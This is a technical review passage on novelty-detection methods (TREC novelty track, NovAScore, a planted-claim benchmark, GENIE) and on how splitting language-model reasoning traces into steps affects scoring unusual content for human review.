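Results were hardly better when the organisers supplied the relevant sentences and asked only which were new. The usual measure was the F-score, which combines precision (the share of returned sentences that are correct) with recall (the share of correct sentences returned). Soboroff (2003), in *TREC 2003 Novelty Track Overview*, reports that returning every relevant sentence as new scored 0.774 that year. A later experiment on the same data reached 0.817 with a word-similarity measure and the threshold that worked best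 on those same topics.

That experiment comes from a preprint that Zhao, Zhang and Ma (2018) posted under the title *The Nature of Novelty Detection*. The journal version, *The nature of novelty detection* (2006), explains why the task is hard. Novelty is a property of individual facts, but a sentence may contain several facts that different earlier sentences have already reported. Suppose one sentence says that a minister has resigned and another says that she was under investigation. A later sentence reporting both facts adds nothing new, although neither earlier sentence covers both.

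A new sentence may repeat information that is spread across several earlier sentences. A system that compares it with each earlier sentence separately will miss the repetition. A system that compares it with all the earlier sentences at once can mistake new information for repetition, because unrelated sentences contribute matching words. Zhao and colleagues first selected the earlier sentences that shared some content with the new one, then compared it with the selected sentences combined. On three collections, this worked at least as well as the older methods, and sometimes significantly better.

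Allan, Wade and Bolivar (2003), in *Retrieval and Novelty Detection at the Sentence Level*, compared seven ways to score a sentence. The simplest counts the words that no earlier sentence contained. If $W_i$ is the set of words in sentence $i$, the score is

$$N_{\text{words}}(i) = \Bigl|\, W_i \setminus \bigcup_{j<i} W_j \,\Bigr|.$$

This was among the best measures in the 2002 track. Cosine distance between word-count vectors had done well on whole documents, but Allan and colleagues expected less of it here because it was known to perform worse on short texts. They also found that the ranking of the measures could reverse when the input still contained irrelevant sentences, as realistic input does. The same could happen when scoring model outputs, which come with unfiltered greetings, disclaimers and restatements of the question.

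Tsai and Zhang later introduced D2S ("document-to-sentence"), a framework that scores each sentence for novelty and then uses those scores to judge the whole document. It has the same three stages as the pipelines described earlier.

### How NovAScore scores a document

*NOVASCORE* (Ai, Gong and colleagues, 2024) kept these stages but replaced sentences with claims. Its system, NovAScore, scores a document from 0 to 1 and labels each of its claims as new or familiar. It works in five steps.

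1. *Extraction.* GPT-4o reads the whole document and lists its "atomic content units". The prompt tells it to replace indirect references such as "this company" with names.
2. *Retrieval.* A database called the ACUBank stores the units of earlier documents with their embeddings. For each unit of the new document, the system retrieves up to five stored units with a cosine similarity of at least 0.6.
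3. *Newness.* One of three tests labels the unit as new ($N_i = 1$) or familiar ($N_i = 0$).
4. *Salience.* GPT-4o also summarises the document. A unit that appears in the summary counts as salient ($S_i = 1$), and any other unit does not ($S_i = 0$).
5. *Aggregation.* A weighted average of the newness labels gives the document's score. The system can then add the document's units to the ACUBank, where they count as familiar from then on.

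The cosine test counts a unit as familiar if step 2 retrieved anything. The entailment test joins the retrieved units into one text and counts the new unit as familiar if GPT-4o judges that the text entails it. In the question-answering test, GPT-4o writes three questions that the unit answers, answers them from the retrieved units, and merges those answers into one sentence. The unit counts as familiar if its cosine similarity with that sentence is at least 0.85.

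If a unit states that a bank's profits fell and the ACUBank contains a statement that they rose, the cosine test would probably classify the unit as familiar, because the two sentences have similar embeddings. The entailment test would classify it as new, because the old statement does not entail it. Joining the retrieved units also handles the minister's case, because two stored statements can together entail a sentence that neither entails alone.

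The weights give salient units more influence. A salient unit has weight $w_s = 1$. The weight of the others depends on $p_s$, the share of the document's units that are salient:

$$w_{ns} = \min\bigl(w_s,\; \alpha (p_s - \beta)^3 + \gamma\bigr).$$

The score of a document with $n$ units is then

$$\text{NovAScore} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} N_i \bigl( w_s S_i + w_{ns} (1 - S_i) \bigr).$$

Ai and colleagues use $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.7$ in one of their settings. For a document with ten units, two of them salient, $p_s = 0.2$ and each non-salient unit has a weight of $0.7 - 0.027 = 0.673$. If one salient unit and three non-salient units are new, the document scores $(1 + 3 \times 0.673)/10 = 0.30$. Because the formula divides by the number of units and not by the sum of the weights, this document would score only 0.74 if all its units were new.

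The document score is an average, so a single new claim has little effect on it. One astonishing claim among 25 gives a score of at most 0.04, while five trivial new details can give 0.2. The labels are also binary, so a reviewer who can read only fifty of two hundred new claims can't use them to decide which to read first. For flagging, the unit labels are more useful than the document score, and the similarities used to assign them may be even more useful because they can be ranked.

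### Why the units are larger than atomic facts

Ai and colleagues define their unit as the smallest group of atomic facts needed to convey a single message. They make it larger than the units used in fact-checking because they think judging what is new in a document requires a broader view than very fine details allow. A message may also span several sentences, so they extract units from the whole document instead of sentence by sentence.

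The choice of unit size also affects the newness labels. Trivial pieces like "String exists" are familiar almost anywhere, so a very fine split would lower an averaged score. A larger unit keeps the message whole, but it has to count as entirely new even when only part of it is, a rule made explicit in the instructions to the human annotators.

It is less clear how large the units actually were. The researchers' written instruction to GPT-4o was to produce elementary units that need no further division, which seems to describe atomic facts better than groups of them. The worked example in the prompt and GPT-4o's default behavior probably had a large influence on the size. The researchers also did not compare their units with smaller ones, so we can't tell from their results whether the larger size helped.

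### Agreement with human judgements

Ai and colleagues evaluated NovAScore on whole documents and on individual claims. The documents were 500 news articles from each of two public datasets in which people had labelled whole articles as novel or not. In TAP-DLND 1.0, annotators compared each article with three source articles. In APWSJ, which contains Associated Press and Wall Street Journal stories, they compared it with everything published earlier on the topic. For the claim-level evaluation, two annotators labelled claims that GPT-4o had extracted from 32 news articles on eight topics.

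| Test of newness | Correlation with labels, TAP-DLND | Correlation with labels, APWSJ | Unit accuracy, 32 articles | Unit macro-F1, 32 articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.545 | 0.447 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Entailment | 0.626 | 0.476 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Question answering | 0.508 | 0.422 | 0.91 | 0.80 |

Entailment did best throughout. If the scores of novel and non-novel articles were normally distributed with equal spread, its correlations of 0.626 and 0.476 would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.87 and 0.78, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. However, about half the articles in both samples were novel, and few real collections are so evenly split.

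Salience weighting contributed little to these results. The researchers searched for the best values of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ on the same two datasets they reported on. For TAP-DLND, the best setting switched the weights off, so 0.626 comes from a plain average of newness labels. On APWSJ, the weights raised the correlation from 0.442 to 0.476, about as much as switching from cosine similarity to entailment did. Some of the gain from weighting may come from tuning on the test data. GPT-4o agreed only moderately with the annotators about which units were salient, with a macro-F1 of 0.6.

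The unit accuracy of 0.94 overstates how well the test works, because a test can score well on this data by calling nearly every unit new. The first article on each topic has nothing before it, so all its units are new by definition, and most units in later news stories are new too. The accuracy and macro-F1 together imply an F-score of only about 0.7 on the rarer class, which was almost certainly the familiar units.

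Ai and colleagues computed each article's score twice, once from the human unit labels and once from the automatic ones. Without salience weights, scores from the entailment labels had a correlation of 0.920 with those from the human labels. Both sets of scores apply the same formula to the same units, so the correlation shows only that the labels agree. No annotator rated the overall novelty of these 32 articles.

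The cosine test ranked the articles better than the entailment test did, with a rank correlation of 0.836 against 0.782. With salience weights, its lead grew (0.758 against 0.567). Rank correlation ignores the size of the scores, but a review queue depends only on their order. With 32 articles the difference could be chance, but it leaves the case for the entailment test, which takes more compute, weaker than the headline figure suggests.

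The annotators' accuracy is also a limit. To check it, the researchers secretly inserted articles whose novelty they already knew. The annotators recognised almost every unit that should have been new, but they wrongly marked as new 18% of the 22 units in two articles that only paraphrased earlier ones.

Annotators found no factual mistakes in the extracted units and judged only 0.1% redundant. Nobody checked how much GPT-4o had left out, so it could have omitted content, as fact-checking decomposers have, without affecting these numbers.

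### An independent test with planted claims

Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, tested NovAScore without using human novelty ratings. They had reason to distrust such ratings, because a metric could agree with reviewers just by recognising good papers. When reviewers for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, agreed in 2022 and 2023 that a submission's novelty was very high or very low, their rating matched its acceptance or rejection at least 93% of the time.

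Their benchmark instead changes the reference set and checks whether a paper's score moves in the right direction. They sampled 100 papers from each of ten areas of AI research and scored each paper, by its title and abstract, against earlier papers in the same area. Then they added some of the paper's own content to the reference set. This makes more of the paper familiar, so its novelty score should fall. A metric passes on a paper if the score falls, and an unchanged score counts as a failure.

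To test partial coverage, Liu and Zhai had a language model extract about seven claims from each paper and reword them. They then added each claim to the end of a different reference paper's abstract, starting with the paper whose wording was most similar. In other tests, they added an exact copy of the paper, a paraphrase of it, its claims in their original wording, or all its claims in a single abstract.

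They tested ten novelty systems, four of which use embeddings. The table compares NovAScore with the two embedding metrics that detected added content most reliably. Yin and colleagues' metric is the distance to the nearest reference paper. Wang and colleagues' metric, relative neighbourhood density, ranks how crowded the space around a paper is.

| Added to the reference set | Nearest-document distance: fell | Neighbourhood density: fell | NovAScore: fell | NovAScore: unchanged / rose |
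|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the paper | 100% | 99% | 73% | 13% / 14% |
| Paraphrase of the paper | 99% | 97% | 49% | 27% / 24% |
| A quarter of the claims, reworded and scattered | 66% | 53% | 43% | 32% / 25% |
| All claims, original wording, scattered | 91% | 88% | 56% | 24% / 20% |
| All claims in one abstract | 79% | 60% | 51% | 27% / 22% |

NovAScore did worse than the nearest-document distance in every row, including the partial-coverage tests, where comparing claims should have been an advantage. Ties explain part of this. But even among the papers whose score changed when a quarter of the claims were added, only 63% moved in the right direction, compared with nearly all for the nearest-document distance.

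The average NovAScore fell only slightly, from 0.642 before any claims were planted in the reference set to 0.593 after all of them were. With a perfect claim-level test, it would have dropped close to 0. The actual fall corresponds to about one unit in twenty changing its label from new to familiar. Liu and Zhai correctly point out that the average fell steadily as coverage rose, but a shift this small would rarely change which papers reached a reviewer.

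Adding text to a reference set can't make a paper's content less familiar, so the rises in score must be errors. The most likely cause is inconsistent answers from the language model. Another possibility is that the planted claims push useful units out of the five that the system retrieves. When Liu and Zhai replaced the whole reference set with papers from a distant field, which should make almost any paper look more novel, NovAScore still fell for 19% of papers and stayed the same for 36%.

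Some of the weakness may come from the implementation. Liu and Zhai ran NovAScore with gpt-5-nano, a small model, at its lowest reasoning setting, while Ai and colleagues used GPT-4o. The planted claims also came from a different extraction prompt than the units NovAScore compared them with. If a unit contains two facts that are in separate planted claims, NovAScore counts the unit as familiar only if it retrieves both claims and the model combines them.

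The results were no better on real cases of overlap. Liu and Zhai collected 197 cases from ICLR reviews in which a reviewer had disputed a paper's novelty by naming an earlier work. They scored each paper with and without that work in the reference set. Adding it should lower the novelty score, but NovAScore fell in 47 cases, rose in 47 and stayed the same in 103, which is what chance would produce. The nearest-document distance fell in 50 cases and stayed the same in the other 147.

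A more thorough comparison of claims can work much better. OpenNovelty, a system in which a language-model agent checks each contribution of a paper against candidate earlier papers, found the planted material in 76 to 78% of papers whose claims Liu and Zhai had scattered, and it raised no false alarms on 99 unaltered controls. This test differed in counting whether the system named a planted source, rather than whether a score fell. OpenNovelty used about half a million tokens per paper, while NovAScore with entailment used about 5,000 per news article in Ai and colleagues' experiments.

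### Why scattered claims escape a nearest-document distance

A nearest-document distance depends on one reference document. If a paper's claims are spread across a hundred documents, one in each, those documents together cover the whole paper, but none of them resembles it closely.

A simple model shows the size of the effect. Suppose that a document's embedding is the average of its sentence embeddings, and that the nearest reference abstract has nine sentences and a cosine similarity of 0.77 with the new paper. That is a distance of 0.23, the average Liu and Zhai measured. Suppose also that each planted claim points in exactly the same direction as the new paper. If the nine original sentences all share the abstract's direction, adding $k$ claims to it gives a similarity of

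$$\frac{9 \times 0.77 + k}{\sqrt{81 + k^2 + 18k \times 0.77}}.$$

Putting one claim in the nearest abstract lowers the distance from 0.23 to 0.19, and putting all seven there lowers it to about 0.08. If the seven claims are spread across seven abstracts, the smallest distance is still 0.19, because taking the minimum doesn't combine partial matches from different abstracts. Each abstract moves only as far as one claim can move it, and the other six started further away, so they are unlikely to become the nearest.

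The measured distances follow this pattern, although the model predicts larger drops than were measured. The average distance fell from 0.230 to 0.211 when a quarter of the claims were planted, and only to 0.206 when all of them were. Putting all the claims in one abstract lowered it to 0.187. Scattering the claims therefore weakens the signal but doesn't remove it, which is why the metric still passed in 66% of cases at quarter coverage.

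Adding a work named by an ICLR reviewer also usually left the minimum distance unchanged, because the median named work was the eighth-nearest neighbour of the disputed paper. Liu and Zhai estimate that combining the twenty or so nearest neighbours would have picked up the named work in more than half the cases.

Neighbourhood density shows the opposite pattern, responding more to several moderately close papers than to one very close paper. It gave a paper a lower score when its claims were concentrated than when they were scattered in only 7% of cases, compared with 69% for the nearest-document distance. NovAScore's averages were almost identical in the two conditions, at 0.594 and 0.593. Whatever its overall sensitivity, it is hardly affected by where the claims are. That suits someone who wants to know whether the individual claims are familiar, but the score doesn't account for the possibility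 that combining familiar claims is itself new.

One way to keep that indifference without relying on a language model's verdicts would be to measure a nearest distance for each claim and average the results:

$$N_{\text{claims}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} N_{\text{near}}(u_i),$$

where $N_{\text{near}}$ is the nearest-neighbour score defined earlier and the reference set now contains the claims of the reference texts. Each claim finds its own match, so scattering would make no difference, and the individual distances could rank claims for review. None of the systems Liu and Zhai tested works this way. It would still inherit the cosine test's trouble with "profits rose" and "profits fell".

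### Comparing answers instead of claims

Scoring claims can also miss differences between texts in tone, point of view or structure, because there may be no single claim that states them. *GENIE* (2026), by researchers at the University of Texas at Austin and New York University, describes a way to compare texts on such features. It asks the same questions about every text and uses the answers as its units.

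The researchers applied the method to stories. A language model proposed features that matter in creative writing, and the researchers grouped the proposals and used six: characters, perspective, plot, setting, social atmosphere and style. For each writing prompt, a model generated questions without seeing these features, then assigned each question to one of them. Fifty prompts produced 1,032 questions. Another model answered the questions for every story and judged how different the answers were.

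If $a_q(d)$ is the answer that document $d$ gives to question $q$, $Q_f$ is the set of questions about feature $f$, and $R$ is the reference set, the novelty of $d$ on that feature is

$$G(d, f) = \frac{1}{|Q_f|} \sum_{q \in Q_f} \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{r \in R} \text{dissim}\bigl(a_q(d), a_q(r)\bigr).$$

The method skips questions that a story does not answer. It outputs six scores, so a reader can see, for example, that a story has an unusual setting but an ordinary plot.

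To test GENIE, the researchers took 100 stories written by language models and had a model change one feature at a time or paraphrase the whole story. They measured the change in score in standard deviations. Changing the plot moved GENIE's plot score by 0.71 but moved the cosine distance between whole-story embeddings by only 0.22. Changing the perspective moved the perspective score by 1.01 and cosine distance by 0.67. Style was the exception, moving cosine distance by 0.68 and GENIE's style score by only 0.38. Paraphrasing moved GENIE's scores by 0.03 on average and cosine distance by 0.45. Both changes from paraphrasing were small enough to pass the researchers' equivalence test, but paraphrasing still moved cosine distance about twice as far as changing the plot did.

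These results show that GENIE responds more to changes in content than to changes in wording. They don't show that the changed stories were more novel, since the editing model generated its alternatives without using the reference stories. Some edits also affected other features. For example, a new narrator can't report everything the old one saw.

The method uses the same questions for every text instead of splitting it into claims, so there is no need to match claims between texts, and the comparison does not depend on how a decomposer divided the prose. But the questions are written from the prompt, before anyone has seen the outputs, so an odd instruction in a medical answer will go unnoticed if no question covers it. NovAScore's question-answering test avoids this problem by writing its questions from the units themselves.

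The other drawback is that GENIE averages over the reference set. The experiment had about 68 reference stories per prompt, so an exact copy of one of them would score at most 1/68, or about 0.015, lower than an answer that matched none. GENIE therefore measures how far a text is from the typical one, and a text that repeats a single rare predecessor still scores as novel.

### From news and papers to model outputs

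These experiments used news articles, abstracts of AI papers and short stories. Only the stories were model outputs, and the researchers measured their novelty without using it to select stories for review. No experiment here gave an expert the highest-scoring claims and recorded whether they were worth the expert's time.

The accuracy figures may not apply to one model's answers to similar questions, which probably repeat each other far more than the material used to test these methods. Between 40% and 68% of the relevant sentences in the TREC data were new, and NovAScore rated well over half the content of the AI papers as new. Suppose instead that only one claim in a hundred is new, and that a test catches every new claim but wrongly calls 5% of familiar ones new. Among 10,000 claims, it would flag 100 correctly and 495 incorrectly, so about five in six flags would be wrong. On the TREC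 sentences, the same test would be wrong in about 7% of its flags or fewer.

If the reference set starts empty, the scorer labels everything in the first output as new, and the review queue fills with claims from early outputs. Starting with a few thousand past outputs would avoid this. If each new output is then added to the set, the reviewer sees a strange claim only once, provided the novelty test recognises later repetitions. NovAScore's results on paraphrased papers suggest that the test would often miss them.

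Length and format also need to match. In the GENIE study, one prompting method seemed to make stories more novel, but the researchers did not trust the comparison because that method's stories averaged about 100 words and the reference stories nearly 500. Model outputs vary in length at least this much, from one-line answers to long reports.

Token use is a smaller obstacle. At 5,000 tokens per document, NovAScore would use about 50 million tokens to score ten thousand outputs about as long as the news articles. OpenNovelty would use about five billion, so it makes sense only as a second check on outputs that a score using fewer tokens has already selected.

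Liu and Zhai's method can be used to test novelty scoring without novelty labels. A team could take routine outputs, insert a claim it is certain its reference set does not contain, and count how often that claim ranks in the top fifty for novelty. Repeating the test on the same outputs with sentences, claims and whole texts as units would directly compare the three, which the published studies do not do.

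## How should a reasoning trace be split into steps before scoring?

Many language models write out their working before they answer. This *reasoning trace* can run to thousands of words, so a reviewer who wants to know where a model tried something unusual needs a score for each part. Claims are an awkward unit for this because a decomposer might drop remarks that state no fact about the world, such as "Wait, I counted those twice", and a list of claims would not show what the model did with each one. Researchers therefore usually divide traces into *reasoning steps*, which are stretches of text each treated as one move in the reasoning.

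Researchers have not agreed on how much text makes one reasoning step. *TRACES* (2026), which tags steps to decide when a model can stop reasoning early, sorts existing definitions into four groups: tokens or sentences, paragraphs, boundaries set during generation, and boundaries that a model adds when prompted. Paragraphs are the most common choice.

### One trace under six rules

Suppose a model has to find how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are multiples of neither 2 nor 5. It writes:

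```
First count the multiples of 2 or 5.
There are 50 multiples of 2.
There are 20 multiples of 5.

That makes 70, so 100 - 70 = 30 numbers are left.

Wait, I counted the multiples of 10 twice. There are 10 of them, so the total is 60.

Therefore 100 - 60 = 40 numbers are left.
```

The second paragraph contains an error, which the third corrects.

| Rule | Units | Where it cuts this trace |
|---|---|---|
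| Sentences | 7 | After every full stop |
| Line breaks | 6 | After every line, so the two sentences from "Wait" stay together |
| Blank lines | 4 | Between paragraphs |
| Marker words | 2 | Before "Wait" |
| Regrouping by a model (one plausible output) | 4 | After the first line, after the third line and before "Wait" |
| Drops in confidence (one plausible output) | 3 | After "That makes 70" and after "Wait" |

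The easiest rules to apply split a trace at sentence ends or line breaks. *PACR* (2025) starts a new step at every line break and at every full stop followed by a space. But models also use line breaks for layout, sometimes in the middle of a formula. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) therefore splits at every line break first, then uses each piece's opening words to decide whether it begins a new step.

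Most work splits reasoning traces at blank lines, according to *Reasoning Jury* (2026). That paper also requires the text before the blank line to end in a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, so that code and long derivations aren't split at every blank line.

Splitting at marker words gives larger units. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) starts a new unit where a paragraph opens with a word such as "Wait", "Alternatively" or "However". "Therefore" is not on its list, so the correction and the final answer in the example form one unit. Marker lists do not transfer well between models. "Therefore" is frequent in traces from the Qwen3 family and less common in those from GPT-OSS, and small models trained on a larger model's traces often use "But" as filler.

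A language model can also place the step boundaries. *Reasoning Jury* warns that a model asked to return a whole trace with step markers may change the wording, and that its boundaries vary from one run to the next. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) avoids changes to the wording by splitting the trace into sentences and lines by rule, then asking the model only which gaps between them are step boundaries. The tokens don't change, so surprisal can still be computed.

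The last rule ends a step at each token to which the model gave a low probability. In *AdaptiveStep*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers and set the threshold so that 2% of all tokens fell below it. The example has roughly 80 tokens, so it should receive one or two cuts. These would seldom coincide with the other rules' cuts, because models are usually confident about line breaks. In *AdaptiveStep*'s mathematics data, only 2.7% of the low-confidence tokens were line breaks, while 21% were in mathematical expressions, which made up 3.85% of all tokens.

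These boundaries, which Liu and colleagues designed for training reward models that grade each step of an answer, suit novelty scoring less well. Every unit except perhaps the last contains exactly one improbable token, so its average surprisal depends mostly on its length. If that token has a surprisal of 3 and every other token 0.1, a 10-token unit averages 0.39 and a 100-token unit 0.13, although neither is stranger. Embeddings don't have this problem but would have to represent fragments that start in the middle of a sentence.

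### How often a blank line marks a real break

*Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) tested the rule of splitting at blank lines on two collections of traces. The researchers sampled 200 blank lines from each collection, and three language models voted on whether the text after each blank line continued the previous thought or moved to another. The thought changed at 33.5% of the blank lines in one collection and 28.0% in the other. It changed between the start and end of a single paragraph in only 2.5% and 1.0% of cases. Splitting at blank lines therefore rarely puts two thoughts in one unit, but about two-thirds of the splits interrupt a thought.

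Paragraphs did less well on a second check, in which *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) labelled each one with the kinds of mental process it contained. About 82% contained one kind, 16% contained two, and 2% contained more. The two results are compatible, since a model can plan and then calculate in one paragraph without changing the subject. In a sample of 100 traces, splitting into sentences instead of paragraphs raised the share of units with only one kind from 73.2% to 89.0%, but also raised the average number of units per trace from 112 to 182.

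*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compared a rule-based splitter that uses marker words with a segmentation by GPT-5 Mini on 545 reasoning traces for graduate-level science questions. The two agreed on 91.5% of units, and nearly all the disagreements were units that the splitter had failed to divide. At 62 units per trace, that is an average of about five mistakes per trace, but many of them came from a minority of traces, and in 79% of traces the splitter got at most 5% of units wrong. GPT-5 Mini had also helped choose the marker words, which partly explains the agreement.

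### When the prompt and the splitter disagree

These checks used traces from models that habitually leave blank lines. Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, shows what can happen when a model does not. The study is a reproduction, and Cochran formally registered its analysis plan before the main runs. It concerns entropy, not novelty, but Cochran had to split traces in the same way.

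The original finding, by X. Zhao, was about how a model's answer settles as it reasons. After each step $k$, the method samples five short continuations and extracts a final answer from each. If $p_k(a)$ is the share of these that give answer $a$, the entropy is

$$H_k = -\sum_a p_k(a) \log p_k(a).$$

The entropy is 0 when all five agree and 1.61 when all five differ. Zhao reported that traces in which the entropy never rises from one step to the next are more often correct. Cochran tested this with four open models on all 1,319 school-level mathematics problems in GSM8K and all 500 harder ones in MATH-500, and the finding held up. For Qwen2.5-7B, traces without a rise were more accurate by 9.6 percentage points on GSM8K and 27.5 on MATH-500.

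Cochran split the traces at blank lines, allowed at most eight units each, and excluded problems with fewer than two steps that yielded an answer. Exclusions ranged from 0.0% of problems for a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to 14.0% (185 of 1,319) for Mistral-7B on GSM8K. Cochran had prompted the models to put each step on its own line. Mistral followed this instruction literally, without adding blank lines between steps, so the splitter often treated a whole solution as one step.

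Cochran reran 100 of the Mistral problems and kept the text this time. All 14 excluded traces had at least two units when split at single line breaks. The mismatch also affected the traces that weren't excluded. For Mistral, the median trace had 2 units under the blank-line rule and 8 under the line-break rule. For Qwen, it had 7 and 25.

The eight-unit cap caused a problem with long traces. About half of Qwen's MATH-500 traces had at least eight units, and the longest had 55. The cap merged the excess text into the eighth unit, so the last entropy value covered one paragraph in some traces and dozens in others.

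In a novelty pipeline, an exclusion rule like this one would hide a seventh of Mistral's GSM8K answers from the reviewer because of their layout. Scoring each of those answers as a single unit would keep them in, but would make unusual lines harder to detect. If a unit holds four lines instead of one, averaging makes an odd line stand out half as much from the noise, assuming the noise is independent. In the trace with 55 units, the eighth step would average 48 paragraphs, and an odd one among them would stand out about a seventh as much. Late steps would be much harder to flag than early ones. If a reference set consisted of Qwen's short paragraphs, Mistral's undivided solutions could also look unfamiliar just because they are longer.

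A table of unit counts for each model would make all of this easy to detect before scoring. It would show how many traces have one unit and how many reach the cap, and Cochran recommends reporting the latter. The study's plan also included comparing line breaks, sentences and 40-token windows, but Cochran did not run that comparison.

### Two tests that move the boundaries

Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, compared boundary rules, again using entropy. They averaged the entropy of the model's next-token predictions over each step, then computed two numbers for each trace. The first is the number of jumps, which are changes between neighbouring steps more than three standard deviations from the average change. The second is the variance of the step values after rescaling each trace to run from 0 to 1. For each question, they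 sampled five traces and checked whether picking the one with the fewest jumps gave more correct answers than picking the one with the most, and whether picking the highest variance gave more than picking the lowest.

With blank lines as boundaries, it usually did. They then repeated the test with fixed windows of 2,048 tokens and with marker words.

| Boundary rule | Fewer jumps: better / tied / worse | Higher variance: better / tied / worse |
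|---|---|---|
| Blank lines | 9 / 0 / 0 | 6 / 0 / 3 |
| 2,048-token windows | 0 / 9 / 0 | 8 / 0 / 1 |
| Marker words | 7 / 0 / 2 | 4 / 2 / 3 |

*(Each cell counts nine combinations of model and benchmark, with 30 questions per benchmark. The blank-line results average three runs and the others come from one.)*

Gwak and colleagues conclude that their findings are robust to the choice of rule. This is fair for jumps with marker words, but the nine ties with windows may only reflect traces too short to contain a jump. Among $n$ changes, none can lie more than $\sqrt{n-1}$ standard deviations from their mean, so a jump of more than three standard deviations requires at least 11 changes. That takes 12 windows, or more than 22,500 tokens. A shorter trace can't have any jumps, and when all five traces score zero, the two selection rules presumably pick the same one.

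Novelty scoring can run into the same limit. If a pipeline flags steps more than three standard deviations from the mean of their own trace, a trace with ten steps or fewer can never produce a flag. Under Cochran's blank-line rule, half of Mistral's traces had two units or fewer.

The variance result depends more on how traces are split. When traces from one of the distilled models on a 2025 competition set were split at blank lines, high-variance traces were right 52% of the time and low-variance ones 33%. Splitting at marker words reversed the order, to 27% and 43%. That 16-point gap is about five questions out of 30, so chance may explain some of the reversal.

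Liu and colleagues used reward models to choose the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, grading each answer by its lowest step score. When the models scored at five random positions instead of at confidence drops or line breaks, the accuracy of the chosen answers changed by about one point at most, and for one of the four models it rose. The exact position probably mattered so little because a reward model bases each score on all the text up to that point. Boundaries could matter more when each unit is scored in isolation, without the earlier text.

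### Why a step is harder to score than a claim

A decomposer can try to make a claim stand alone, but a reasoning step such as "so the total is 60" depends on the lines before it, and most of what could make it unusual is how it relates to those lines. For example, citing a theorem about prime numbers is routine in a number theory problem but surprising in a geometry problem, even if the sentence is the same.

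Embedding each step alone would give both sentences the same vector. Instead, one can run the whole trace through a model and average its internal vectors over only the tokens in each step. Those vectors also reflect the preceding text, so the two uses of the theorem can get different vectors. But the vectors for neighbouring steps then share much of their content, and a step may look unusual only because its problem is unusual.

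Embedding the entire trace up to each step is a third possibility, and it needs a correction. Suppose the embedding $P_k$ of the first $k$ steps is the average of their individual vectors $z_1, \dots, z_k$. Adding step $k$ then changes it by

$$P_k - P_{k-1} = \frac{z_k - P_{k-1}}{k}.$$

The twentieth step moves the trace's embedding by only a twentieth of that step's distance from the earlier steps. Late steps will therefore look unremarkable unless the scorer multiplies the change by the step number $k$ or compares it with changes at the same position in other traces.

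An unusual step can also affect the scores of the steps after it. If the model in the example had not noticed the double counting, it would have continued with 30, and every later line would have been an ordinary calculation with a wrong number. In other traces, an early mistake leads to contradictions, and the steps that deal with them look stranger than the mistake did. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) measured how far a model's hidden states (its internal vectors) move between steps. Traces with right and wrong answers did not differ significantly in the distances between early steps, but they did differ in the distances between late steps, as deviations accumulated.

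The highest-scoring step may therefore come well after the one that matters, so a reviewer needs to see the earlier steps too. A good new idea should spread to later steps in the same way. If the third step introduces an unfamiliar lemma and the next ten use it, all eleven could score high, and one idea would take up eleven places in the review queue.

Steps also serve different purposes. Openings restate the problem, checks repeat earlier work, and corrections point out a mistake. If the reference set is mostly ordinary derivation, the scorer would flag the correction "Wait, I counted the multiples of 10 twice" because it is far from the reference steps, but miss the faulty line "That makes 70" because it is close to them. Much the same would happen in every trace where a model corrects itself.

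Giving each kind of step its own reference set would prevent this, and hidden states seem to contain enough information to sort the steps. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) trained simple classifiers on Qwen3-8B's hidden states to recognise the reasoning operation in a stretch of text. They reached an average AUROC of 0.971 on stretches without factual errors and 0.955 on stretches with them, so even faulty steps can usually be assigned to the right set. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* found that hidden states also differ by a step's position in the trace, which is a reason to compare first steps with other first steps.

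Sorting steps by kind works best when each unit contains only one kind, which favours sentences over paragraphs. Sorting also leaves few examples of rare kinds. A nearest-neighbour distance can work with a few hundred reference steps, but a Mahalanobis distance requires estimating how the references spread in every direction, and a few hundred steps are too few when the vectors have thousands of dimensions.

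### Detecting unusual steps in mathematics

Ordinary embeddings are a poor fit for mathematical text. In *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report that "2+3+4=?" had a cosine similarity of 0.65 to "8-0+9=?", which is nearly the same exercise, but 0.83 to "x^2\*y^3\*x^4=?", a different kind of problem, apparently because those two strings share more tokens. Answers overlap even more, since unrelated problems can all have the answer 4. They also embedded written solutions from five areas of mathematics and used Mahalanobis distance to tell the areas apart. The AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.92, depending on the pair.

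Their remedy is to follow the embedding through the layers of the language model. For each layer $l$, they fit a Gaussian distribution to the embeddings of familiar answers and compute the Mahalanobis distance $\text{MD}_l$ of the new answer's embedding $y_l$. The score is the average change in that distance from layer to layer:

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \bigl| \text{MD}_l(y_l) - \text{MD}_{l-1}(y_{l-1}) \bigr|.$$

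The idea came from observing the embeddings of a model fine-tuned on simple arithmetic problems. In the later layers, the embeddings changed little on familiar problems but kept changing on unfamiliar ones. With Llama 2 7B, the score separated the familiar problems from competition mathematics with an AUROC of 0.988 and from other arithmetic datasets with an AUROC of 0.926. Mahalanobis distance on the output embedding scored 0.749 and 0.445, respectively. The method is somewhat sensitive to smoothing. A smoothed version improved a smaller model's result on competition mathematics but cut the 0.926 to 0.570.

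"Trajectory" in the title refers to layers, not steps. Wang and colleagues average over all the tokens in an answer to get one score. Averaging over the tokens of one step would give a score for that step, but they don't test this, and both of their models are now old.

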